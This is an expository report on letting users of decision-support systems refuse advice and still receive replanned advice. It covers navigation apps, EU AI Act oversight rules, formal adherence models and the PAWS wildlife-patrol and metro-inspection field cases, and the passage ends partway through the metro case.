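# Optional advice: letting users of decision-support systems refuse a recommendation and still receive the next one

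## What it means for advice to be optional

Decision support is software that recommends an action, or takes one that a person can reverse, while the person stays responsible for the decision. Examples include route planners, warnings in hospital prescribing software and steering assistants in cars. Some of these systems give a user who does not want to follow the advice only two choices, to comply or to stop using the system. Optionality is the design principle that users should also be able to refuse or change one piece of advice and still receive the next. *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) lists the principle under that name among the factors that designers should consider when they build AI for socially useful ends.

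The most familiar system with this property is probably the navigation app. If a driver passes a turn because roadworks have closed the street, the app computes a new route from her current position, and she can follow or ignore that one too. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, used in-car cameras and phone screen recordings to compare the routes taken by 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, with the routes the app first recommended. Over 65 trips, the drivers left the recommended route 153 times. Some met blocked roads or gated estates that were missing from the app's map, so they took another road and waited for the app to re-route. Others never intended to follow the route. One woman drove her usual way to work and kept the app Waze running for its traffic reports.

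Now suppose the app stopped giving directions after the missed turn, or the driver had to pull over and enter her destination again. She would be just as free to drive past the turn, but she would lose help with the rest of the trip just as she left her planned route. Bosch's e-bike navigation has a milder version of this problem. The help page *Route recalculation* explains that the software normally computes a way back to the planned route after a rider leaves it. When it cannot, for example because there is no internet connection, the display shows only a dashed line in the direction of the route.

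This report uses several everyday words in fixed senses. An intervention is any single act by which a system tries to change what the user does, such as a suggestion, a prompt, a warning, a block, or a movement of the steering wheel. To refuse advice is to not follow it, whether by rejecting it openly or just ignoring it. A driver who passes a recommended turn has refused. To override is to act against a recommendation or cancel an automated action. To disengage is to switch the system off or stop using it, as when a driver closes a navigation app, so that no further advice comes. Replanning means computing new advice from where the user is now, after the user did not follow the earlier advice. Google's help page for navigation in Google Maps describes a button for closing navigation, and it also explains that users can choose a different route by tapping one of the alternates shown in gray.

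### Four conditions

When a manufacturer or a regulator calls advice "optional", the word can cover any of four conditions:

1. The user can refuse the advice.
2. Refusing costs the user little.
3. The system stays on after the refusal.
4. The next advice starts from the user's actual situation.

A system can let users refuse its advice but make refusing difficult and offer them no alternative. A route planner for delivery vans, for example, might let drivers reject a route only by switching the planner off. A driver who finds a road closed would then have to switch it off, explain why to a supervisor and wait through a slow restart, after which the planner would recommend the same closed road. The maker could still truthfully call the advice optional, because nobody forced the driver to follow it.

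Refusing a recommendation can burden the user to different degrees, and designers control much of that burden. The usual terms come from warnings that interrupt an action. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss before continuing, while a hard stop blocks the action until someone else permits it or the user changes the order. Other burdens appear only later. Samson and Sumi compared actual travel times with the apps' estimates for the recommended routes. Trips with a single deviation took 0.13 minutes longer than estimated on average, and the eight trips with more than five deviations took 14.63 minutes longer. These figures are a poor measure of the delay caused by refusing, because the spread was very wide and a driver who meets trouble on the road may both deviate more and arrive later. They fit the impression that leaving the route once added little time.

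The condition about the user's actual situation is hard to meet because a situation includes more than the user's position. The apps in the study computed new routes from the car's current position, but on some trips they treated deliberate refusals as missed turns and directed drivers back toward the route they had just rejected. This led to clusters of further deviations in the same area. Bosch's software also tries to return cyclists to the original route, which helps a cyclist who took a wrong fork but is little use to one who turned off because a bridge was closed.

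Good replanning depends on knowing why the user refused, or at least guessing well, but a refusal alone gives little indication of the reason. A driver in the study took his regular route for months with Waze running, believing the app would learn it, but the app still did not recommend that route first. Samson and Sumi suggest that future apps could infer from repeated deviations that a driver dislikes a route, or let the driver report this by voice or a quick touch.

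### The principle as Floridi and colleagues stated it

Floridi and colleagues reviewed 27 projects in AI for social good and identified seven factors. Optionality belongs to the factor they call "receiver-contextualised intervention", which means fitting what the software does to the recipient and their circumstances.

The paper's reasoning starts from a trade-off over time. Software that never intervenes preserves the user's autonomy but learns nothing about what the user wants, so its designers have no basis for fitting later interventions to that user. If it intrudes too much, the user may reject it, which rules out later interventions altogether. Each intervention therefore has to be judged partly by its effect on later ones. The paper also holds that unnecessary interventions disillusion the user and are often just as problematic as missing ones.

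The paper supports its argument with two examples. A reminder system for people with cognitive disabilities brought a prompt back later if the user declined it. Officers using wildlife patrol software, however, could take a different route only by disengaging from the software. The paper concludes from the patrol example that users should be able to "ignore an intervention, but accept subsequent, more appropriate interventions".

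The paper then lists five dimensions of an intervention. Four come from McFarlane's earlier research on how computers interrupt people: the characteristics of the person who receives the intervention, how the person and system coordinate, the meaning or purpose of the intervention, and its overall effects. The fifth, optionality, lets the user either ignore all the advice or take charge of the process and ask for a different intervention that fits better. Under the corresponding best practice, designers should build systems in consultation with the people who use them or are affected by them, with an understanding of the other dimensions, and with respect for users' "right to ignore or modify interventions".

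Users can sometimes ignore advice without being able to modify it. One of the drivers that Samson and Sumi followed wanted to skip a toll road because traffic was still light. His app had a setting to avoid tolls, but he had not turned it on before setting off and could not do so while driving. He ignored the instruction but had no way to make the app take his reason into account when planning the route.

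The principle is also stated in weaker and stronger forms. The best practice gives people the right to ignore interventions, which they can exercise by ignoring all advice or switching the system off, and its wording does not require the system to stay on afterwards. The requirement for later and better advice comes from the discussion of the patrol software. This stronger version is the one worth testing, because almost any program with an off switch satisfies the weaker one.

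Even on the strong reading, the principle is a default with exceptions. Floridi and colleagues want designers to consider each best practice in advance and leave it out only for a clear, demonstrable and morally defensible reason. They argue for the principle using example cases and did not run an experiment. *Ethical AI for Social Good* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) repeats the passage with the same examples and no new data.

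The argument makes two predictions that could turn out false. The first is that a right to refuse keeps people using a system they would otherwise abandon. It might do this by reducing reactance, the urge to do the opposite of what one is told when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. The second is that people who refuse now will accept better advice later. Researchers can check this by measuring adherence, the probability that a user follows a given piece of advice, before and after a refusal. Habituation works against this prediction, because people respond less to a prompt or warning as it repeats and may come to ignore a system that stays on. Whether users are right to refuse depends on their discernment, meaning how well they tell good advice from bad, accept the good and refuse the bad. If discernment is poor, optional advice may keep people using a system whose best advice they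 reject. Researchers have very rarely compared a system that stays on after a refusal with one that switches off, so most of the evidence on these points is indirect.

### Interrupting a system without shutting it down

A related idea comes from research on automation at work. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) asks how people can step into an automated process for a while and then hand it back. Herrmann uses "intervention" for what the person does to the system, whereas Floridi and colleagues use it for what the system does to the person. This section therefore calls Herrmann's sense "temporary interruption".

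A temporary interruption ends by itself after a set time or a certain event, or earlier if the user wishes, and the system remains active in the background throughout. The main contrast is with an emergency stop, which ends the process, so that somebody has to restart it. Restarting may be slow and awkward, so people may avoid the button and let the process run even when they would like to correct it, or they may find a workaround.

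Herrmann gives the example of the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car merges closely in front of a truck at a motorway entrance, the assistant may brake although the driver sees no need. Some drivers switch it off for that reason and occasionally forget to switch it back on, which brings back the danger of serious rear-end collisions that the assistant is meant to reduce. Herrmann proposes a button that would suspend the assistant for a preset period, after which it would come back on and signal that it had done so. The driver may be right that the braking was unnecessary, but switching the assistant off also prevents later interventions, including any needed to avoid a collision.

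After the pause, the assistant resumes with its earlier settings rather than replanning, so it may brake again at the next motorway entrance. Herrmann treats a lasting change as a separate step, called reconfiguration, and illustrates the difference with an office coffee machine. Turning a knob adds water to one cup, and the next person still gets the usual coffee. If nearly everyone turns the knob, somebody should consider changing the preset amount. For the trucks, repeated interruptions at motorway entrances could justify software that uses location data to suppress the braking there and gives the driver a clear warning. People would make the final decision on such a change. Decisions about single cases leave more room for new circumstances. For example, a warehouse manager might hold back an automatic order until a storm has passed, or reject a decision until new information arrives.

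Herrmann's chapter also ranks user actions in six levels of mental effort. Pausing a process or rejecting a decision takes the least. Taking over by hand or amending the decision takes more, and changing the underlying data or thresholds takes more still. The upper levels involve experimenting, planning for future cases and managing side effects across several systems. If the ranking is right, ignoring advice is easier than getting it modified, and a designer who wants users to get it modified will have to work at it. Refusing can also require support from outside the interface. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an automated maintenance request only if their organisation backs them.

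Herrmann proposed the levels based on a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, without an empirical study, and concedes that no complete interface of the proposed kind exists yet. Such interfaces would also be hard to study in a laboratory because they are meant for exceptional problems that experimenters cannot foresee or reliably reproduce.

### The right to disregard an output in EU law

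The nearest legal counterpart is *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 4(d), the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under paragraph 4(e), they must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

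Paragraph 4(d) secures the ability to refuse. The article does not limit the consequences that refusing may have for the overseer, beyond a general requirement that oversight be effective and that providers enable it as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The words "in any particular situation" suggest case-by-case refusals, which would be hard to reconcile with a system that shuts down at every refusal, but the article does not require the system to stay on. It also does not mention replanning, so a provider could satisfy paragraph 4(d) with a system that repeats the rejected recommendation indefinitely. The power to refuse belongs to the designated overseer, who may not be the person the advice concerns.

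Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current start dates: 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms these dates. Systems on the market before then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

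*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem and tests of compliance as likely to be complex. Much everyday decision support may never face such tests. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a product, but according to the European Union's amending regulation, software intended solely for user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function. On that ground, at least, an ordinary navigation app would probably fall outside Article 14.

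## Theory: what is gained and lost when users may refuse advice

Most decision-support systems give advice repeatedly, so one piece of advice affects the next. Floridi and colleagues argue that a user's response to advice helps the system give later advice, but that users may stop using a system that intrudes too far. The reminder software they describe timed each new prompt by the patient's responses to earlier ones. Letting users refuse single pieces of advice is supposed to provide this information without driving them away. The value of this right depends on how often the advice is wrong, how well users can tell, and what happens after they refuse.

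### How much advice users follow

Suppose a system gives ten pieces of advice, and each one suits the user with probability 0.8, independently of the others. She follows the advice that suits her and refuses the rest. If refusing carries no penalty and the system keeps giving advice after a refusal, she follows eight pieces on average.

Now suppose her first refusal ends her use of the system. She follows the first piece of advice with probability 0.8. She follows the second only if both suit her, which has probability 0.8², and so on up to 0.8¹⁰ for the tenth. These probabilities add up to about 3.6, so on average she follows fewer than half of the 8 pieces she would have followed if she could refuse advice and continue.

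The gap widens as the series gets longer. A user who leaves at her first refusal follows only four pieces of advice on average, even if the series never ends, while a user who can refuse and stay follows an average of 80 out of 100. Better advice narrows the gap. If each piece suits the user with probability 0.95, a user who leaves at her first refusal follows an average of 7.6 out of ten pieces, and one who can refuse and stay follows 9.5. In an intermediate case, a user who has a 50% chance of leaving after each refusal follows about 5.2 of the original ten.

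The calculation assumes that refusals do not change how the user responds to later advice, but they could make her more or less likely to follow it. If the system learned enough from her first refusal to raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, she would follow about 8.6 pieces instead of 8. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from continuing to advise the user after a refusal, and fairly little comes from learning. If she instead began to ignore half of the suitable advice after her first refusal, perhaps through habituation, she would follow about 5.8 pieces. If she ignored all advice from then on, she would follow 3.6, the same as with a system that shut down.

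The value of staying after refusing a recommendation also depends on how independent the system's mistakes are. If a system suited each user either always or never, users who refused its first recommendation would lose nothing by leaving. Staying is most valuable when the system is usually right and its mistakes are scattered rather than concentrated on particular users.

### When users misjudge the advice

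The calculation also assumes that users judge every piece of advice perfectly. Real users refuse some good advice and accept some bad advice. Let p be the share of advice that is good. Following a good piece gains 1, following a bad piece loses L, and refusing either counts as zero. Users refuse a share r of the good advice and accept a share s of the bad.

If advice is compulsory and users always follow it, each piece is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. If advice is optional, each piece is worth p(1 − r) − (1 − p)sL. Subtracting the first from the second shows that optional advice is better when

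(1 − p)(1 − s)L > pr.

The left side is the harm that users avoid by refusing bad advice, and the right side is the benefit they lose by refusing good advice. With p = 0.8, r = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the condition becomes 0.1L > 0.16, so L must exceed 1.6. If a good route saves a driver ten minutes, a bad one must delay her by more than sixteen minutes for her to gain from being free to refuse.

The condition depends heavily on discernment, which researchers can estimate from the records of deployed systems. If users refuse good and bad advice at the same rate, so that r = 1 − s, the condition reduces to (1 − p)L > p. This holds only if the advice does more harm than good overall, in which case users would be better off with no advice at all. Improving the advice also strengthens the case for making it compulsory, unless users get better at judging it. If p rises to 0.95 while r and s stay the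 same, L must exceed 7.6.

The principle of optionality is mainly directed at systems that let users comply or leave, which are a more usual alternative than compulsory advice. If a user with the same r and s leaves for good at her first refusal, she receives about 3.7 of the ten pieces of advice on average, counting the one she refuses. The table gives the total value of ten pieces of advice under each design when p = 0.8, r = 0.2 and s = 0.5.

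| Design | L = 0.5 | L = 3 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 7.0 | 2.0 | −8.0 |
| Comply or leave | 2.2 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Optional | 5.9 | 3.4 | −1.6 |

Optional advice beats comply-or-leave when the advice that users follow does more good than harm, which here means when L is below 6.4. It is the best of the three designs when L is between 1.6 and 6.4. Above 6.4, the user would do better without the system, so keeping her in it prolongs the harm. In practice, some users would comply reluctantly rather than leave, which would move the comply-or-leave figures closer to the compulsory ones.

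### Advice for people who follow only some of it

The value of one instruction often depends on whether the user follows the next. Suppose the main road to a driver's destination takes 60 minutes. A shortcut takes 40 minutes if she also follows a second instruction partway along, and 90 minutes if she does not. If θ is the probability that she follows the second instruction, the shortcut takes 40θ + 90(1 − θ) minutes on average, which is less than 60 only if θ exceeds 0.6. A planner should therefore recommend the main road to a driver whose θ is 0.5, even though the shortcut is faster for someone who follows every instruction.

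Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) developed a general theory of this problem in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step, a person in some state chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what to do in every state.

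The theory involves two policies: a baseline policy, which describes what the person does without advice, and the algorithm's recommendations. What she actually does is a mixture:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

Most algorithms look for the recommendations that would work best if people always followed them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet look for those that work best when people sometimes deviate. They leave open why people deviate, and prove that the best recommendations are the same under several explanations. For instance, the person may deviate at random, or she may deviate wherever it does the most damage, as long as her adherence never falls below a set level θ.

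They show that advice designed for perfect adherence can be worse than no advice. In a small example, the algorithm's plan leads through an unfamiliar state, which they compare to a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. A doctor who follows the whole plan does slightly better than with her usual practice. If she follows the first step and then returns to her old habits, she ends up in a much worse state and stays there. When each reward counts half as much as the one before, usual practice earns 0.5 and the full plan earns 0.55. A doctor who follows each recommendation half the time earns only 0.275, and the plan beats usual practice only if adherence exceeds 0.95. Giving later rewards more weight can make the loss arbitrarily large for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1.

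Advice that takes adherence into account avoids this problem. It never does worse than the baseline, because the algorithm can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. The best recommendations change in steps as adherence rises, and above some level they are the same as for perfect adherence. Designers can also ignore the problem when one decision does not affect the next, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients.

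Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated the loss in two standard kinds of problem. In the first, a machine wears out and needs repair. When the baseline was never to repair it, advice designed for perfect adherence lost up to 13.3% of the achievable return, but nothing once adherence reached 0.88. When the baseline was to repair the machine once it had broken, the largest loss was about 4%. In the second, a simplified drug-dosing problem, the largest loss was 6.5% if the baseline was always to give a low dose, and close to zero if it was always to give a high one. Designers therefore need to know how often people refuse advice and what they do instead.

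Some practical evidence suggests that adjusting advice in this way can help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends box sizes to packers. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders on which packers were more likely than not to overrule the algorithm. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

The theory takes for granted that people can refuse advice and still receive more, because a policy covers every state and so includes advice for whatever state follows a refusal. It also assumes that nobody disengages. It can therefore show how to advise people who may refuse, but not whether they should have that right. For most of their results, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also assume that the algorithm's model of the problem is correct, so a refusal never corrects a mistake. This is why they can suggest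 that raising adherence is always beneficial. But in a variant of their small example where neither the algorithm's plan nor the usual practice is the best possible, someone who follows only part of the advice can do better than either.

They also treat adherence as known and fixed, though they admit that it may change as people gain or lose trust in the algorithm. If designers know only a range for adherence, they get the best guaranteed result by planning for the lowest value in it. Even a range is difficult to estimate, because when the algorithm recommends what a person would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether she followed the advice.

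Replanning changes the answer in the road example. Suppose a driver who refuses the second instruction gets a new route from where she is, and this cuts the slow trip from 90 minutes to 70. The shortcut now takes 40θ + 70(1 − θ) minutes on average, so it is worth recommending once adherence exceeds one third. The driver whose adherence is 0.5 should now take it, and she saves five minutes on average compared with the main road. Replanning thus affects the advice a planner should give before anyone has refused. The planner can recommend routes that would otherwise be too risky, because a refusal adds less delay.

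### When unsuitable advice makes users leave

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies the risk of losing the user altogether. In its model, a platform repeatedly chooses how strongly to act on a user, for example how many newsletters to send her or how far to turn down her air conditioning when the power grid is under strain. Stronger actions typically earn the platform more, but each user has a hidden limit, and if an action exceeds it, she leaves for good. The platform knows how these limits vary across the population but not what any particular user's limit is.

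Johari and Schmit prove that the best policy is to choose one level and keep to it, rather than start low and increase the level for as long as the user stays. A plan might start at a low level and then move to a higher one. A user whose limit is below the low level leaves immediately, and she would also leave if the platform started at the higher level. If her limit is above the low level, she stays, and the higher level is then the best choice given what the platform knows. The platform may as well use the higher level from the start, because the first step provides no information that would change its next move.

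The best constant level maximises the reward multiplied by the share of users who tolerate it. If the reward equals the level and users' limits range evenly from 0 to 1, that level is 0.5. Half of the users leave at once, and a user who would have tolerated 0.9 stays at 0.5 for ever. The best level is also constant if each user's limit varies randomly from one occasion to the next, but it is lower, because every action risks losing the user again. In the same example it is about 0.24 if each reward counts 10% less than the one before. A platform can use what it learns from departing users to treat later users better, but the users who have left don't benefit.

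The conclusion changes when a user may stay after an action she dislikes. Johari and Schmit give the example of phone notifications. An annoyed user might turn them off, but most often she just ignores one, which the platform can treat as a sign of dissatisfaction. The platform's best policy is then to raise the level after a success and lower it after a sign of dissatisfaction, which gradually narrows the range where the user's limit could lie. At some point the risk of another trial outweighs the possible gain, and the platform settles on a fixed level. In one computed example, where users leave after half of the actions that exceed their limit, a user with a limit of 0.9 never receives a level close to it.

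This result is probably the best formal support for Floridi and colleagues' argument that a response now can improve later interventions. If the only way to refuse is to leave, a refusal still provides information, but the system can't use it to adapt to the person who refused.

In the model, when users are very likely to stay after an unwelcome action, the platform's best first action is stronger than it would be if every such action drove them away, because the platform can aim at the most tolerant users first and adjust for the others later. When users are likely to leave and the platform cares enough about the future, its best first action is gentler. A secure right to refuse could therefore encourage designers to make their first advice more intrusive, at least if they care mainly about the platform's reward.

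The model has no separate measure of the user's welfare. It also gives every unwelcome action the same chance of driving her away, however many came before. Johari and Schmit suggest a limited budget of patience as a possible extension. Most importantly, they treat the probability that a user stays as given. The model shows the value of keeping a user who refuses, but only evidence about real users can show whether an easy way to refuse makes them more likely to stay.

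### When going against a recommendation carries a penalty

A recommendation can make users reluctant to refuse it, even if the software makes refusing easy. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who treats a recommendation as the default and expects to suffer if she departs from it and turns out to be wrong.

One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. She gets information in the courtroom that the algorithm lacks. She can err by jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, or by releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. In their model, she also faces a personal penalty if she errs by going against the recommendation, but not if she errs by following it.

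Suppose the two errors are equally bad, each with a loss of 1. The judge should then release a defendant if she thinks the chance of trouble is 50% or less. Now suppose she bears an extra loss of 1 if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he causes trouble. When the algorithm recommends jail, she will release the defendant only if she puts the risk at one third or less. If she puts it at 40% after taking the recommendation into account, she will jail him even though she thinks release is the better decision.

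McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional and psychological reasons for such costs. A bad outcome may draw more scrutiny if a doctor departed from the recommended procedure, and a manager will find it harder to explain a poor hire if an algorithm advised against the candidate. The costs are often larger for one type of error than for the other. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The psychological reason is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If people judge the outcome against what the recommended action would have produced, doing worse feels especially bad.

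As a result, people follow recommendations too often and waste some of their own knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation policy leads to worse decisions than giving no recommendation. The penalty discourages people from refusing good advice, but it also leads them to accept more bad advice. Adherence rises even as decisions get worse, so high adherence is not good evidence that a system helps. A legal right to disregard an output, such as the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, does not remove this kind of penalty. Herrmann describes the same difficulty in noting that employees need their organisation's backing before they dare to reject an automated request.

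McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers have the algorithm less often give the recommendation that distorts decisions, or let it answer "don't know" when it is unsure. If this neutral answer carries no penalty, designers can choose the recommendations so that decisions are on average at least as good as those of the person alone or the algorithm alone. Withholding can also help when the user sees a risk score instead of a recommendation, because hiding the middle scores, though it removes information, frees people to use their own judgement in borderline cases. The model covers a single decision, so it does not show whether the penalty also affects later advice.

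### When users accept advice that leaves them worse off

People may also accept bad advice even when there is no penalty for refusing it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated 250 travellers in an artificial city over 60 days. Each day after work, a traveller chose a leisure activity, such as a museum visit or a meal out, and a recommender suggested places to go. The traveller could accept a suggestion or choose a place independently. The recommender still made new suggestions on later days after a refusal, so the advice was optional in the strong sense.

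Uğurel and Yabe measured the net benefit of each trip (the value of the activity minus the cost of getting there). They compared the last day's results with those of matching runs that had no recommender. An ordinary recommender, which ranked places by criteria such as ratings and popularity, left 43.8% of travellers better off and 39.7% worse off. It raised the average net benefit only from 0.052 to 0.089 on the simulation's scale. The travellers it harmed lost 0.387 on average. Popular places were often too far away to be worth the trip.

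Here too, withholding doubtful advice helped. One version of the recommender made a suggestion only if its expected shortfall against the traveller's best alternative was below a set limit. It made no suggestion 45% of the time, and the average net benefit rose to 0.242. The share of travellers left worse off fell by about a fifth, to 31.3%, although Uğurel and Yabe's conclusion gives the reduction as roughly 30%. Stricter limits brought the average benefit back down because they also blocked useful suggestions. Even a hypothetical recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences left 27.8% of travellers worse off, because it did not account for traffic or what travellers would otherwise have done.

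The right to refuse protected the simulated travellers so little because they had very little ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which left their refusals not far from random. A traveller with average trust in platforms and an average wish for autonomy starts with a 52% chance of accepting a suggestion. More trust raises that chance, and a stronger wish for autonomy lowers it. The chance also depends on the recommender's score for the place and on how many suggestions the traveller has accepted before. Whether the place is worth the trip affects the decision only through the recommender's score.

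Real travellers may do better, because they can often see for themselves that a restaurant is too far away. Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge that they have not validated their simulated travellers' behaviour against data on individuals. These travellers cannot abandon the recommender after a bad evening, and refusing one suggestion does not make them less likely to accept the next, so the simulation cannot show whether optional advice keeps people using a system. The 39.7% figure depends as much on how Uğurel and Yabe assumed people respond to advice as on the quality of the advice.

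## Field cases: blocked routes and advice that could not adapt

The patrol software in Floridi and colleagues' example, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), suggests routes for foot patrols in protected areas where poachers set snares. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) describe in *Deploying PAWS* how their first version failed in the field and how they rebuilt it.

PAWS treats patrolling as a Stackelberg security game, in which patrollers commit to a randomised plan and poachers observe it before choosing where to strike. It divides the area into cells and values each cell mainly by how many animals live there. A team that always visits the cells with the most animals leaves the others unprotected, so PAWS computes how often the patrol should visit each cell, and the team varies its routes to match.

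### Two routes that patrollers could not follow

The first test took place over three days in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in spring 2014. One suggested route ran straight across a body of water, and the patrollers walked along the water instead. In November 2014, a team tried the software on a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest. One route led north over ground so steep that it would have been extremely difficult to cross, so the patrollers headed northwest, where the ground was gentler.

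The first version planned on a grid of 1 km squares and had no information about terrain, such as lakes or slopes. The patrollers were clearly right to refuse in both cases, because they could see an obstacle that was missing from the software's model.

Other recommendations were impossible because the first version computed how often to visit each cell without checking whether any set of routes could achieve those frequencies. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with four cells and three possible routes, each of which starts at the base camp and covers the base camp's cell and one other. The patrol must therefore cover the base camp's cell at least as often as the other three put together. No team could carry out a plan that covers the base camp's cell with probability 0.8 and the others with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, because the last three add up to 1.2.

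### Did the officers have to leave the application?

Floridi and colleagues write that the officers could not deviate from a route "without disengaging from the application". Fang and colleagues describe a different arrangement for the regular patrols in Malaysia, where PAWS computed the routes before the team set off. The patrollers carried a printed map, a handheld GPS and a booklet for recording their findings. They would have liked a single device that collected data and displayed the suggested routes, but Fang and colleagues mention this only as future work. A team that left the suggested route therefore had no program to switch off and still had the rest of the route on paper to return to.

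This description covers the later, regular patrols. Fang and colleagues don't say what the team in Uganda carried or whether either team rejoined the suggested route after avoiding the obstacle.

Floridi and colleagues are more accurate if "disengaging" means losing the benefit of the software. The route was printed, so once the Malaysian team had turned northwest, PAWS could not recommend how to spend the rest of the day from there. The patrollers could refuse a recommendation, apparently with few consequences, and they still had the rest of the printed route. The case is therefore a better example of a system that cannot replan than of one that shuts down when the user refuses.

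### Giving patrollers fewer reasons to refuse

Fang and colleagues responded mainly by improving the routes. They kept the 1 km cells as the areas to protect, but divided each into pieces 50 m across to represent the terrain. On average, a day's patrol could reach about 9,000 of these pieces, far too many to consider every path through them.

They then built a "street map" of the forest. The software first works out which pieces people can cross easily, counting ridgelines and earlier patrol tracks as easy and lakes as closed. Next, it selects access points, which are mostly easy crossing places on the boundaries between cells but also include base camps and mountaintops. A day's patrol could reach about 194 access points on average. Finally, the software joins the access points within each cell by the path that takes the least effort. These paths tend to follow ridges, streams and river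 banks, which animals, poachers and patrollers all use.

The software measures effort as an equivalent distance on flat ground. On gentle slopes, each kilometre of ascent adds eight kilometres, with some corrections, so a 2 km path that climbs 250 m counts as about 4 km. A separate formula covers slopes of 20 degrees or more, and the software excludes slopes above 30 degrees. It also adds distance when a path leaves the preferred terrain. A day's route must start and end at the base camp, and its adjusted distance can be no more than 10 km.

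The street map still allows around a trillion routes, so the software avoids listing them all. It first computes how often the patrol should visit each cell. Because nobody knows exactly where the animals are, it looks for frequencies that would never do much worse than the best plan made by someone who did know. It then searches for a mix of routes that would produce those frequencies. If there is none, it adds a constraint that rules those frequencies out, such as the rule about the base camp, and computes the frequencies again. The result is a set of routes, each with a probability. There are 12 routes on average, not counting those with a probability of 0.001 or less.

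A human planner uses this set to prepare the patrol. For each route, the planner sees the probability, distance, estimated difficulty, an elevation chart and the predicted chance of finding signs of animals and people. The planner can then reject a bad route before anyone walks it. A looser design could show patrollers only where poaching is likely and let them choose the route. They would have less advice to refuse, but they might fall into habits that poachers could learn.

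A longer article on the project, *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017), describes a smaller problem with the routes. Some led up to a mountaintop, a short way down the other side and back up again, because the software could only connect base camps and points on cell boundaries. These short descents annoy patrollers, who skip them. Fang and colleagues therefore made mountaintops access points too, so that a route includes the descent only when it covers ground with many animals. Floridi and colleagues expect responses to advice to improve later advice. The patrollers' responses did so here, but only because developers changed the software. Some developers had also gone on patrol, which confirmed for them how much ridgelines and steep ground matter.

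Teams using the rebuilt version patrolled 130 km and found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, such as old poachers' camps and markings on trees. Earlier patrols in the same area had found 0.57 per kilometre over 625 km without PAWS. The rate for animal signs was 0.41 with PAWS and 0.18 without it. Fang and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers and had different objectives, but they still treat the results as evidence that PAWS works. The rate of human signs was higher, at 1.09 per kilometre, on ground the patrollers had never visited, but they covered only 20 km of it and so found only about 22 signs there.

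Some evidence suggests that patrollers accepted the better advice. They said the new routes were easier to follow than those in the first trial, and on one route in August 2015 they mostly kept to the suggested path. This fits the prediction that people who refuse bad advice will accept better advice later. However, Fang and colleagues did not count how often teams deviated before and after the repair. Planners also said the most probable routes were close to what they would have planned themselves, so following those routes may be weak evidence that patrollers are willing to take advice.

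Better routes give users fewer reasons to refuse, but they do not help a user who still has to. A map based on contour lines will not show a fallen tree. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 article that patrollers on unfamiliar routes may have to work out the best way around unexpected obstacles, and that not every patrol has the experience and equipment for this. With replanning, patrollers would lose less by refusing, as the driver on the shortcut did in the previous section. To replan in a forest, PAWS would need a recommendation for every access point and every distance the team could still walk that day, which is more than a printed map can hold.

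### From a plan to a policy

Researchers built a replanning system for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles metro. The metro had no ticket gates, so sheriff's officers checked tickets in stations and on trains. Their patrols had to be unpredictable, since passengers who knew when to expect a check could ride without a ticket at other times.

An earlier system called TRUSTS gave each team a list of checks for its shift, each with a set place and time. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) report in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* that interruptions broke the schedule in four out of five trials. An officer who stopped to write a citation could miss her next train, and the rest of the list might no longer apply. Officers often then abandoned the whole schedule. Longer schedules are more likely to be disrupted. If each check has a 10% chance of delaying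 the team, the team will complete ten checks without a delay on only about 35% of shifts.

Most of these officers were late because they had an arrest to make or an emergency to deal with, not because they had refused the advice in the usual sense. They still needed a new plan just as much as a patroller who has walked around a lake.

Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2013), in *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, found that even a small amount of disruption could have a dramatic effect on patrols. Delle Fave and colleagues field-tested a solution that replaced the fixed plan, which lists actions in order, with a policy, which gives an action for every state. Here, a state is a combination of place and time.

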